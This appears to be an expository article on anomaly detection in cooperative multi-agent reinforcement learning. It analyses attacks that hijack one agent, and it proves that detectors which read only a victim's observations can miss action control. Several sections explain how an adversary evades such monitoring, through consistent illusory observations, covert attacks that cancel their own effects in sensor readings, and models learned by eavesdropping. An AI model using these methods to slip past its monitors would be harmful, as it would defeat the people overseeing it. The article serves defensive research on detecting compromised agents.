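# Limits of per-agent anomaly detection when an adversary controls a victim's actions

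## Teams of learned agents and how one member can be compromised

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act together for one shared reward. The agents may be warehouse robots, units in a computer game or voltage controllers on a power grid. An adversary who takes control of one agent can use it against the others. A common defence is anomaly detection, in which a program learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when the data depart from it. Such a program can run inside each agent and check its incoming observations. But an adversary who controls an agent's actions does not need to alter its observations, and teammates who watch those actions may notice trouble that the agent's own detector misses.

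### The team and its formal model

Simple Tag is a small simulated benchmark game in which a team of three predators hunts one prey, which is not part of the team. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) uses a version in its experiments where a hunt lasts at most 25 time steps. At each step, each predator receives an observation of 16 numbers and responds with an action. All three then receive the same reward.

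The usual formal description of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. An earlier paper from 2023 by Kazari, Shereen and Dán, in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple (N, S, {Aᵢ}, R, P, {Oᵢ}, γ), with these parts:

- N is the set of agents, here the three predators.
- S is the set of states. A state is the complete situation at one moment, including where everyone is and how they are moving.
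- Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive. An observation is private to the agent and usually covers only part of the state.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the agents together take the joint action a.
- R(s, a) is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

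The agents try to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. By time t, agent i has a history τᵢ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ) of its own observations and actions. Its policy πᵢ, in practice a neural network, maps this history to its next action. The policy uses the history because the latest observation may omit something the agent saw earlier.

Every agent on the team receives the same reward, which depends on what all of them did. A drop in the reward is not enough on its own to identify which agent caused it.

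Developers often train these teams centrally and then let each agent act alone. In QMIX, a widely used algorithm, each agent has a network that estimates the value of every available action from that agent's own observations. During training, a mixing network uses the values of the agents' chosen actions and the full state to estimate the team's reward. Correcting that estimate also corrects the individual networks. After training, each agent picks the action its own network rates highest, without using the mixing network or the full state.

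They drop out because sensors have limited range and the bandwidth for sharing observations is limited. A deployed team therefore usually has no participant that holds the whole state and could act as a central guard. More importantly for an attacker, the agents learned their policies among partners that were doing their best, and those policies typically stay fixed after deployment. That training did not prepare them for a partner that works against them.

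### What one bad member does to the others

In their 2025 experiments on Tag, Kazari and colleagues gave an adversary control of one predator's actions and trained it to minimize the team's reward. The other two predators kept their usual policies, so for the adversary they were part of the environment. Average reward per hunt fell from 101.8 to 64.9. A predator that moved at random reduced it nearly as much, to 68.1. Both losses are about a third, roughly what one might expect from losing one of three predators.

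The results are quite different in Pistonball, another of the test games, where ten pistons move together to roll a ball. The unattacked team scores 228.6. That score falls by about 12% when one piston moves at random and by 64% when a trained adversary controls it. One piston in ten could not do that much damage merely by failing to help, so the adversary must be disrupting the work of the other nine.

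The first analysis of this weakness in cooperative teams, by its authors' own account, came from Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their test bed was a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. A team of five units, two Stalkers and three Zealots trained with QMIX, fights an enemy team of the same make-up. One Stalker is the victim. The adversary cannot move it directly and can only falsify what it observes, so the attack has two steps:

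1. The adversary uses reinforcement learning to work out which action by the victim would hurt the team most in each situation.
2. It alters the victim's observation slightly, using the gradients of the victim's network, until the network itself ranks that harmful action first.

Some harmful actions are hard to induce because the victim's network scores them far below its top choice. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty in the first step that steers the adversary towards actions the second step can induce.

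The team's reward fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%. (The paper's table of results gives the starting rate as 99.8%.) The fall to 0% is less impressive than it looks, because the two sides have equal forces and almost any serious handicap makes the team lose. A Stalker choosing its actions at random already left the team winning only 3.4% of its games.

Lin and colleagues reduced the reward by 10.65 when they controlled the Stalker's actions and by 10.62 when they only falsified its observations. The changes to the observations were small, adding up to 8.3 on average across 96 features that each range from −1 to 1. An adversary who can reach only the sensors may therefore do practically the same harm as one who has taken over the agent, though this result comes from one scenario, and falsifying the observations required access to the victim's network parameters.

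The victim's behaviour in these games was conspicuous. It left its team at once, hid until the others were nearly beaten, then walked towards the enemy to be killed. Occasionally it drew teammates after it. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes much the same behaviour when the adversary controls a unit's actions directly. The unit hides behind its team while the others attack as normal, but its actions also affect its teammates' decisions, and they lose. Agents that have learned to coordinate respond to one another, so an adversary who controls one agent can exploit the others' responses.

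A later paper, *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), studies which members an adversary would most want to control in teams of 50 to 400 agents. In a simulated battle with 144 agents on the team, the team's reward was about 731 when an adversary fully controlled 18 agents chosen at random, and about 505 when it controlled 18 chosen by the paper's method. Agents on the front line were more valuable to the adversary than those in the middle of the crowd. The paper's estimates also show that a single adversary can make its neighbours perform worse. In a taxi-dispatch task, for example, it blocked other taxis from reaching the busy centre.

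Some attacks require less knowledge than the one by Lin and colleagues. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) assumed an adversary who can read and disturb the agents' observations but knows nothing of their actions, rewards or policies. The adversary trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, then adds the small disturbances that make this prediction as wrong as possible. For example, two units that should be shooting at the same weakened enemy now disagree about which enemy is weak. Observations from 1,000 time steps were enough to prepare the attack, which made episodes of a food-gathering game up to 285% longer. But the attack was strongest when it hit at least half of the agents, so it is weaker evidence about teams with a single victim.

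Monitoring only the team's reward can miss these attacks. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) falsified the observations of a few members of teams that must respect safety limits as well as earn reward. Safety violations rose substantially while the task reward held up.

### How to score a detector

An anomaly detector watches a stream of data and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. Most detectors in this literature score how normal the recent data look and compare the score with a threshold. The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and missed anomalies.

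Kazari and colleagues (2023) count these errors by episode. The true positive rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the detector raises an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of unattacked episodes in which it raises one. This measure is strict because a single false alarm at any step makes the whole episode a false positive.

This invented example uses the lowest normality score from each of eight hunts in Tag. The scores are −0.2, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.9 for the four unattacked hunts, and −0.7, −1.1, −1.3 and −1.6 for the four attacked ones. An alarm goes off whenever the score falls below the threshold.

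| Threshold | Attacked hunts with an alarm | True positive rate | Unattacked hunts with an alarm | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| −0.3 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked episode looks less normal than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Here, only one of the 16 such pairs is in the wrong order (−0.7 against −0.9), so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

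An AUC of 0.94 is high, but it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. If an adversary attacks 10 hunts in 10,000, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will raise about 100 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. When attacks are rare, a detector needs to catch them at a very low false positive rate, and two detectors with the same AUC can differ considerably in how many they catch at that rate.

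The AUC also doesn't measure how quickly an attack is detected. Kazari and colleagues define time to detection as the average number of steps from the start of the attack to the alarm, or to the end of the episode if no alarm comes. If the attacks in the example begin at the first step and the threshold is −1.0, three alarms come after 4, 6 and 8 steps, and the missed attack counts as the full 25. The average is 10.75 steps, which gives the adversary more than two fifths of the hunt to do damage.

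### Why robust training is not enough

The main alternative to detection is to train teams so that attacks do less harm. In adversarial training, for instance, developers expose the agents to simulated attacks while they are still learning. Unlike a detector, which must first gather evidence, this training protects the team from the first step. But it relies on a known model of the attack, as Kazari and colleagues pointed out in 2023. It also only reduces the harm, without revealing that a member is compromised, so the team keeps working with that member.

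Once a detector identifies the victim, the operators can remove or replace it, or the remaining agents can switch to policies that don't rely on it. In 2020, Lin and colleagues suggested two defences. The first was to treat every agent as a possible adversary during central training. The second, which is close to the later peer detectors, was to have each agent estimate its teammates' action values or rewards and use the estimates to spot a malicious one. The two are compatible, and using both would presumably make sense when much is at stake. The 2023 experiments measured how well and how fast the observers found the victim, but not how much reward the team recovered once it was gone.

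To evict a compromised member, the team also needs an alarm that identifies which member it is. If the team removes a healthy member by mistake, it is weaker and still contains the compromised one. Kazari and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that a single-agent detector applied centrally to the whole team can detect an attack but cannot identify the victim. If each agent has its own detector, every alarm comes from a known agent, but whether that is enough to identify the victim depends on how much of the victim the adversary controls.

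## What the victim's own detector can and cannot see

### Four degrees of control

An adversary who compromises an agent may control its sensors, its actuators, both of these or the entire machine. To the teammates it makes little difference which. As Kazari and colleagues pointed out in 2023, they perceive the victim's misbehaviour only through its actions, whatever caused those actions. For a detector inside the victim, the degree of control determines what data it receives:

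1. The adversary falsifies the observations. The victim's own policy then reacts to a situation that does not exist, as in the StarCraft attack by Lin and colleagues.
2. The adversary substitutes the actions. The victim observes the true situation and its policy picks a sensible action, but its body carries out another.
3. The adversary falsifies the observations and also substitutes the actions.
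4. The adversary controls the whole agent, including the detector.

In the fourth case, the adversary decides whether the detector raises an alarm, so the operators learn nothing from an alarm or its absence. They can guard against this by running the detector on separate hardware that the adversary can't reach. That leaves them with one of the first three cases, where the detector works as designed and the outcome depends on the data it reads.

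### Detectors of unfamiliar observations

Own-observation detectors run on one agent and use only what that agent observes. They come mostly from research on single agents, and their designers were concerned with noisy sensors, tampered images and situations missing from the training data.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector from the agent's own policy network. (A revised version appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024.) It works as follows:

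1. Run the trained agent under normal conditions. For each observation s, record the output of the network's last layer but one. This list of numbers, f(s), is the network's summary of the observation just before it chooses an action.
2. Group the summaries by the action the agent chose. Fit a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to each group c, with mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c.
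3. For each new observation, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group, M(s) = min_c (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c).
4. Raise an alarm if M(s) exceeds a critical value from the chi-squared distribution.

The Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to the normal spread in the same direction. If a group has two uncorrelated features with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the point (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9 and the point (0, 3) has a squared distance of 2.25. With two features, the critical value for a 5% false alarm rate is 5.99, so only (3, 0) raises an alarm.

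That rate applies to single observations. If steps were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per step would produce at least one false alarm in about 72% of 25-step hunts. Limiting false alarms per episode therefore requires a much stricter threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on Atari games by corrupting the observations in three ways: adding random noise to the screen, altering it to push the policy towards its least likely action, or replacing it with an image from a different game. A second version of the detector fits each Gaussian to the most compact subset of the data, so that a few corrupted observations among the normal ones do not distort the fit.

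The approach is still in use. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a learned summary of measurements from a physical system and uses the result to choose between a learned controller and a different one.

In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) proposed a simpler method for policies that output a probability for each action, as many do. It uses the entropy of those probabilities, H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it concentrates on one. With four actions, the entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Training should lower the entropy in the situations the policy encounters, so high entropy may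 mean that a situation is new.

They tested this on CoinRun, a platform game that can generate any number of levels. In each of 40 runs they trained a policy on four levels, and they kept the eight policies that learned to score the maximum. The detector then had to separate states in the training levels from states in new ones. Across the eight runs, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76 with the fully trained policy and from 0.71 to 0.78 with a snapshot taken after the first training update. The theory doesn't predict that a nearly untrained policy would give the better detector, since training is supposed to produce the difference in entropy. The experiment also had no adversary, which could make detection harder. A successful attack on the observations can leave the policy almost certain of a harmful action, so its entropy is low.

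For the distance and entropy detectors, the four degrees of control work out like this:

| What the adversary controls | What reaches the detector | What the distance detector can register | What the entropy detector can register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Falsified observations | Changes that move the network's summary away from all normal groups | Changes that leave the policy undecided |
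| Actions | True observations | Unfamiliar situations that the bad actions lead to | Such situations, if the policy is undecided in them |
| Observations and actions | Whatever the adversary supplies | Flaws in the falsified observations | Flaws that leave the policy undecided |
| The whole agent | Whatever the adversary allows | Nothing reliable | Nothing reliable |

Neither detector uses the action the agent carries out. Zhang and colleagues use actions to form the groups, but M(s) is the distance to the nearest group, whichever action that group belongs to. If the policy chooses "left" and the adversary makes the agent go right, M(s) is the same as if the agent had gone left. The entropy doesn't change either, because it depends only on the policy's output.

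### The trace that bad actions leave

In 2023, Kazari and colleagues called it suboptimal to let each agent run such a detector for itself, because this does not account for an adversary with complete control over the victim's actions. Their 2025 paper repeats the point, and its introduction goes further and calls the existing single-agent detectors ineffective in many multi-agent applications. Both papers state this in a sentence or two without deriving it. Spelled out, the argument might run:

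1. The detector's output depends only on the observations the victim has received so far.
2. The detector raises an alarm when these depart from what the victim observes in normal operation.
3. Under action control, the observations are genuine.
4. The adversary substitutes an action after the observation has arrived. At the first step of the attack, the detector therefore has exactly the data it would have had without one.
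5. From the next step on, the observations can differ only because the substituted actions have changed the situation.

The detector can therefore catch the attack only through this indirect trace. Its performance depends on the size of the trace and has an exact limit.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the victim's observation histories in normal episodes, and P₁ the distribution in attacked ones. Any detector amounts to a set A of histories on which it raises an alarm. Its true positive rate is P₁(A) and its false positive rate is P₀(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set of histories:

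TV(P₀, P₁) = max over A of |P₁(A) − P₀(A)| = ½ Σₕ |P₁(h) − P₀(h)|

It follows at once that

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁).

The bound holds for every detector that reads only these histories. This includes detectors that first compress the observations, as Zhang and colleagues' does, because compression never increases the distance.

Suppose, for instance, that a predator's observations reveal only how far from the prey it ended up, with these probabilities:

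| Final distance to the prey | Normal hunts | Attacked hunts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Far | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.2. A detector that raises an alarm after every "far" hunt reaches the limit exactly, with a true positive rate of 0.4 and a false positive rate of 0.2. But a detector that raises a false alarm in one of every five hunts is useless in practice. Raising an alarm after only one in twenty "far" hunts would lower the false positive rate to 1%, but would catch only 2% of the attacks.

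A distance of δ also limits any detector's AUC to ½ + δ − δ²/2, which is 0.68 here. The best detector for this example reaches 0.63.

A hijacking that leaves only a small trace in one hunt can become detectable over many. In 100 independent hunts, a healthy predator would finish far from the prey about 20 times and a hijacked one about 40 times, a difference that is easy to see. By then, however, the adversary has spoiled many hunts. The detector would also have to count how often familiar situations occur. One that only flags unfamiliar observations would never react, because finishing far from the prey is an ordinary outcome that the predator met in training.

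### Victims that check their own actions

The argument overlooks that most robots can measure what their motors do. If the policy commands a left turn and the wheels turn right, the victim could detect the mismatch by comparing the two, without waiting for the consequences. The comparison requires only a log of the policy's commands and a reading from the actuator, not a model of normal behavior. It works even if the policy is random, because the victim can log the action it sampled.

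A victim without such a reading can often work out the same thing from its next observation. A predator that ordered a move to the left can predict roughly how the prey's relative position should change. If the position changes as though the predator had moved right, something is wrong with the actuator. Each observation may be ordinary on its own and still be impossible as the result of the action the policy ordered. In terms of the bound, adding the log of orders to the detector's history can make the distance between normal and attacked histories much larger.

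Zhang and colleagues' detector would need only a small change to do something similar. It could measure an observation's distance to the group for the action the agent carried out, rather than to the nearest group. An observation that normally leads to "left" would then look odd when paired with "right". Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Kazari and colleagues have tested this change.

The claim that the victim can't detect action control therefore holds only for detectors that read observations alone. A victim that also checks its actions would probably catch a crude hijacking of its actuators, so the adversary has to defeat that check too. It could falsify the actuator feedback and any observation that would reveal the substitution, which amounts to controlling both observations and actions. It could also take over the detector or its log.

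The adversary could also replace the policy itself. The motors would then carry out the adversary's commands, so comparing commands with movements would show no discrepancy. To detect the replacement, the victim would have to run a protected copy of the original policy on the same observations and compare its outputs with the commands.

Whether the victim's detector can be trusted therefore depends on how the adversary got in. An adversary who tampers with the link between the computer and the motors may leave the detector intact, but one who takes over the computer may well control the detector too, since it usually runs on the same computer as the policy. Kazari and colleagues define action control by its effect, which is that the victim takes a different action from the one its policy would have taken, so their definition covers both cases.

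### How large is the trace?

A second objection is that bad actions may change the victim's observations so much that even a simple detector would flag the change. The StarCraft unit that abandoned its team and hid must have observed a battle quite unlike those it was trained on. In such cases the distance between the two distributions may be close to 1, and the bound would then not rule out reliable detection.

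An appendix to the 2025 paper by Kazari and colleagues contains the closest thing to a direct measurement. They adapted Zhang and colleagues' detector to teams, let each agent track its own observations, and tested it in two simulations, Tag and Multiwalker. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package together and lose a large amount of reward if they drop it. Each robot observes its own legs and joints and takes noisy measurements of its surroundings and neighbours.

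The original detector needs a limited number of distinct actions to form its groups, whereas the actions in these games are continuous. Kazari and colleagues therefore divided each dimension of the action into three intervals. This gives 3⁴ = 81 possible groups in Multiwalker and 3⁵ = 243 in Tag. They also reduced the network's summaries to 30 numbers each. The results, with the team reward under each attack for comparison, were:

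| Attack on the victim's actions | Multiwalker: reward | Multiwalker: AUC | Tag: reward | Tag: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.7 | – | 101.8 | – |
| Trained to minimise team reward | −107.6 | 0.61 | 64.9 | 0.55 |
| Also trained to look normal to teammates | −96.9 | 0.55 | 65.1 | 0.52 |
| The same, with more weight on looking normal | −89.6 | 0.52 | 69.2 | 0.51 |
| Random actions | −75.6 | 0.50 | 68.1 | 0.50 |
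| Small changes to the normal actions | −42.7 | 0.50 | 90.4 | 0.50 |

Random actions reduced the robots' reward by 63 points, yet the detector did no better than guessing. Against the most damaging attack in the same two games, detectors based on a teammate's actions reached an AUC above 0.99. Having each agent monitor its own observations was therefore a poor way for these teams to detect attacks on actions.

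The test is weaker evidence about a detector inside the victim. Kazari and colleagues justify the method by noting that the victim's actions can disturb what the *other* agents observe. Throughout their evaluation, they count an attack as detected when any agent other than the victim raises an alarm, and the appendix gives no different rule. The scores may therefore measure only how well teammates detect side effects in their own observations. That would help explain the score of exactly 0.50 for random actions in Multiwalker. Random forces on a robot's joints should put its legs in strange positions, so that score would be odd for a detector that reads those positions.

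The design may also have weakened the detector. Three intervals per dimension are coarse, so one group can contain quite different movements. The score is the distance to the nearest group, so an unusual observation can look normal by lying close to any one of up to 243 groups. Kazari and colleagues tried only this adapted detector, in two games, and didn't test a victim that compares its orders with its movements.

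A low AUC also does not show that the trace is small. Because the total variation distance limits the AUC, a score of 0.61 implies a distance of at least 0.12, but the true distance could be far larger, and a better detector might exploit it. The experiment is good evidence against one way of monitoring a team, but it does not establish how well the best possible detector inside the victim would perform under action control.

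### Observations that are false but consistent

An adversary who can also control the victim's observations can deliberately leave less evidence of the attack. Ordinary observation attacks tend to alter each observation only to mislead the policy at that moment, so the resulting sequence may be physically impossible. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies how much harm an adversary can do while keeping the whole sequence believable.

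The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much an attack changes the distribution of the victim's histories of observations and actions. It is the average, over normal histories, of the logarithm of a history's probability without the attack divided by its probability with it. An ε-illusory attack minimises the victim's expected reward while keeping this divergence at or below ε. A perfect illusory attack changes the observations but has a divergence of exactly zero.

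The total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), so a small divergence also makes this distance small. If the divergence is 0.02, for example, no detector reading these histories can have a true positive rate more than 0.1 above its false positive rate. At zero divergence the two rates are equal, so the detector does no better than chance.

The paper's smallest example shows how such an attack can do harm. A system starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks one of two actions, and its reward depends on whether the action suits the state. Without an attack, its expected reward is 1. If the adversary always reports the wrong state, the expected reward falls to 0, but the victim then observes state 1 with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3, so it could notice the attack after enough episodes.

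A perfect illusory attack reports state 2 whenever the true state is 1, and reports state 1 in half of the cases where the true state is 2. The victim then observes state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 and state 2 with probability 2/3, the same as without an attack. Yet the report is false in two thirds of all episodes, and the expected reward falls to 1/6. The adversary does slightly less harm than it could, but the attack is undetectable. This works only because the starting state is random. If the system always started in the same state, the victim could detect a false report.

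For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues falsify the first observation of each episode and keep later observations consistent with it. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, the adversary mirrors the first observation, so that a pole leaning left appears to lean right. Every later observation comes from a simulation that starts at this false position and responds correctly to the victim's actions. The victim in effect plays a normal episode in the simulation while the real pole falls over. The adversary needs an accurate model of the environment and a starting position that is as likely as its mirror image.

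The victim in these experiments used Haider and colleagues' detector, which relies on a learned model of how the environment behaves. Franzmeyer and colleagues set it to raise an alarm in about 3% of unattacked episodes. They compared their attacks with an ordinary attack, in which the adversary learns to minimise the victim's reward without trying to stay hidden. The table gives the victim's average reward in four simulated tasks, with the share of episodes that raised an alarm in brackets.

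| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught nearly every ordinary attack but did no better than chance against the perfect illusory ones. To avoid detection, the adversary had to give up almost no harm in CartPole, but in Hopper, where the agent controls a one-legged robot, the perfect attack left the victim with about 70% of its normal reward. The limit on changes to the observations was also five times as high for the perfect attack as for the other two attacks.

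In HalfCheetah, a simulation of a running robot, the ε-illusory attack raised no alarms, whereas normal episodes raised some. The falsified observations may have been more regular than the real ones. A detector that also flags overly regular data might do better here, but it would do no better against a perfect illusory attack.

In a small study, ten graduate students watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. They called 34% of the unattacked videos suspicious, compared with 32% of those under an ε-illusory attack and 81% of those under the ordinary attack.

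Each of these victims was a single agent whose body carried out its policy's commands. A victim that compared those commands with its movements would therefore have found no mismatch.

An adversary that controls only the victim's observations must find false ones that are believable and also mislead the policy into doing harm. If it also controls the victim's actions, it can show the victim a simulation of ordinary teamwork, in which each action the victim chooses has its usual effect, while carrying out whatever actions it likes in the real environment. If the simulation is exact, the total variation distance between what the detector sees with and without the attack is zero, however great the damage. Control engineers call the corresponding attack on physical plants a covert attack.

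### How good the adversary's simulation must be

An exact simulation is hard to achieve in a team because it has to reproduce both the environment and how the teammates would have responded to actions the victim never actually took. An adversary will usually have to learn this by watching.

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this situation for a single agent. Their adversary first eavesdrops and estimates how the system moves from one state to the next. It then takes over the controls and feeds the agent false states drawn from this estimate. The agent has no model of the system, only a learned Q-function, which gives the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes action u in state x and acts optimally afterwards.

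A correct Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which requires Q(x, u) to equal the average of r + γV(x′). Here r is the immediate reward, x′ is the next state, V(x′) is the value of the best action there and γ is the discount factor. The agent can test this by averaging Q(x, u) − r − γV(x′) over all the times it has encountered each state-action pair. If the observed states are real, the average should settle near zero. If they come from a flawed simulation, the next states occur in the wrong proportions and the average drifts away from zero.

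The agent's own Q-function is not perfect either. If its error is at most ε̄, the averages in normal operation can be as large as (1 + γ)ε̄, so the agent raises an alarm only above that level. Let Φ be the smallest drift that the adversary's errors cause at any pair of state and action. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the test is certain in the long run to catch the attack and avoid false alarms, whatever policy the agent follows, if and only if

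Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε̄.

This is called the information advantage condition. With γ = 0.4, the value used in the simulations, and an error of 0.1, the alarm level is 0.14 and the drift must exceed 0.28. If the adversary attacks only half the time, the drift is diluted and must exceed 0.56. An adversary with an exact model causes no drift.

Under this condition, detection depends on how the agent's learning error compares with the adversary's. The adversary's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t_b, where t_b is the number of steps it has watched, and the agent's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t_a, where t_a is its own training time. To keep its advantage, the agent has to train for a time proportional to t_b. Simulations of a random walk with 11 positions, with 1,000 trials for each combination of training times, were consistent with this. A straight line separated the combinations where the agent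 usually caught the attack from those where it usually didn't.

The required training time also grows with the factor (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 at γ = 0.4 and about 4 million at γ = 0.99. Kazari and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for their teams, and it is a common choice. An agent that plans far ahead may need an impractical amount of training before this test protects it.

Rani and Franceschetti present the linear requirement as a lower limit for every detection algorithm. However, their proof relies on the information advantage condition, which they derived for their own test, so it doesn't rule out a better test. The guarantee also assumes a finite number of states and an attack that continues indefinitely, whereas a hunt in Tag ends after 25 steps.

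The race tends to favour the adversary once a team is deployed. If the agents stop learning at deployment, t_a stays fixed, while an eavesdropper can keep increasing t_b as long as nobody notices.

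## Covert attacks on control systems and what neighbours notice

Control engineers have equations for many of the systems they run, such as canals, water networks and power grids. They can use these equations to prove that an adversary who controls both the commands and the sensor readings at one site can hide completely from that site's detector. They can also prove when a neighbouring site will detect the attack.

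### How a covert attack works

Smith described the covert attack in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (2011) and returned to it in *Covert misappropriation of networked control systems* (2015). The adversary sits on the network between a plant and its controller. It adds a signal to the controller's commands, uses a model to calculate the signal's effect on the plant, and subtracts that effect from the sensor readings sent back to the controller.

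Smith simulated an attack on an irrigation system in which a reservoir feeds two canals through sluice gates. The adversary lowered the water in the first canal from 0.64 to 0.54 metres while the controller's reading stayed at 0.64. When the controller later raised its target to 0.94 metres, the water rose only to 0.84, but the reading showed 0.94. The largest visible sign was a 0.03-metre deviation in the second canal's reading, which lasted ten minutes after the attack began. Smith expected noise and small disturbances to mask it.

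The plant must be linear and not change over time, and the adversary needs a model of it and access to the commands and readings. The adversary doesn't need to know anything about the controller. In a linear plant, the effects of separate inputs add up, so the adversary can calculate the effect of its own input alone and subtract it from the readings, without knowing the plant's state or the disturbances acting on it.

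### Why the victim's detector registers nothing

Take an invented plant with a single number x as its state, which changes according to

x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + u(k),

where u(k) is the command at step k. The sensor reads the state exactly. The controller keeps the state at 10 by ordering u = 2 at every step, since 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10.

From step 0, the adversary adds 1 to every command. Let d(k) be the resulting drift, the actual state minus the state without the attack. It starts at 0 and follows d(k+1) = 0.8d(k) + 1, so it grows to 1, 1.8, 2.44 and on towards 5. The adversary computes the same sequence and subtracts it from the reading, so the controller receives ỹ(k) = x(k) − d(k).

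The detector at the plant relies on a state estimator, a program that runs the plant's equation in parallel with the plant and corrects itself from the readings. (Control engineers call it an observer.) With x̂ for the estimate and L for the strength of the correction, it computes

x̂(k+1) = 0.8x̂(k) + u(k) + L(ỹ(k) − x̂(k)).

The residual is the measured output minus the predicted one, r(k) = ỹ(k) − x̂(k). A large residual raises an alarm. Under attack, it develops as follows:

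1. The true state obeys x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + u(k) + 1.
2. Subtracting d(k+1) = 0.8d(k) + 1 gives the reading, ỹ(k+1) = 0.8ỹ(k) + u(k). The adversary's 1 has cancelled out, and this is the equation of a healthy plant.
3. Subtracting the estimator's equation gives r(k+1) = (0.8 − L)r(k).

The last equation has no term for the attack. With L = 0.5, the residual shrinks to 30% of its size at each step with or without an attack. Noise in the plant or the sensor would add the same terms in both cases. Checking whether each command has its expected effect doesn't reveal the attack either, because the falsified readings respond to the commands exactly as they should. The controller keeps sending a command of 2 while the true state climbs to 15.

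This argument holds for an attack of any size. If the adversary added 100 instead of 1, the state would drift by 500 and the reading would still be 10. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field, accordingly puts no upper limit on the damage from a covert attack by an adversary who knows the plant perfectly.

The argument depends on the accuracy of the adversary's model. If the adversary believes the factor is 0.7 when it is actually 0.8, it computes a drift that levels off at 3.33. With the command still at 2, the reading gradually rises to 11.67 and the residual settles near 0.48 instead of zero. Smith thought the model's error in practice need only stay within the margins the controller's designers had allowed for, and left a more exact limit to later work.

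The adversary may also be detected while learning the model. *Covert System Identification Under Timing Constraints* (2026) studies this on industrial networks. If operators often change the plant's targets, an eavesdropper can learn the dynamics just by watching the plant respond. When the plant is in a steady state, the adversary has to disturb it to learn anything, and the operators may detect the disturbance.

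### What reaches the neighbour

Now add a neighbouring plant with state z and its own command v, which the victim's state influences with strength 0.1:

z(k+1) = 0.5z(k) + v(k) + 0.1x(k).

The victim's control unit sends the neighbour its estimate of x so the neighbour's detector can account for this influence. The victim's estimate is based on falsified readings, so it stays at 10 and the neighbour's detector calculates an influence of 1. The actual influence depends on the true state and differs from the calculated value by 0.1d(k).

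| Step | True state of the victim | Victim's reading | Victim's residual | Unexplained influence on the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 12.44 | 10 | 0 | 0.244 |
| 8 | 14.16 | 10 | 0 | 0.416 |
| Long run | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

The adversary has falsified the data about the victim's state, but the true state still acts on the neighbour.

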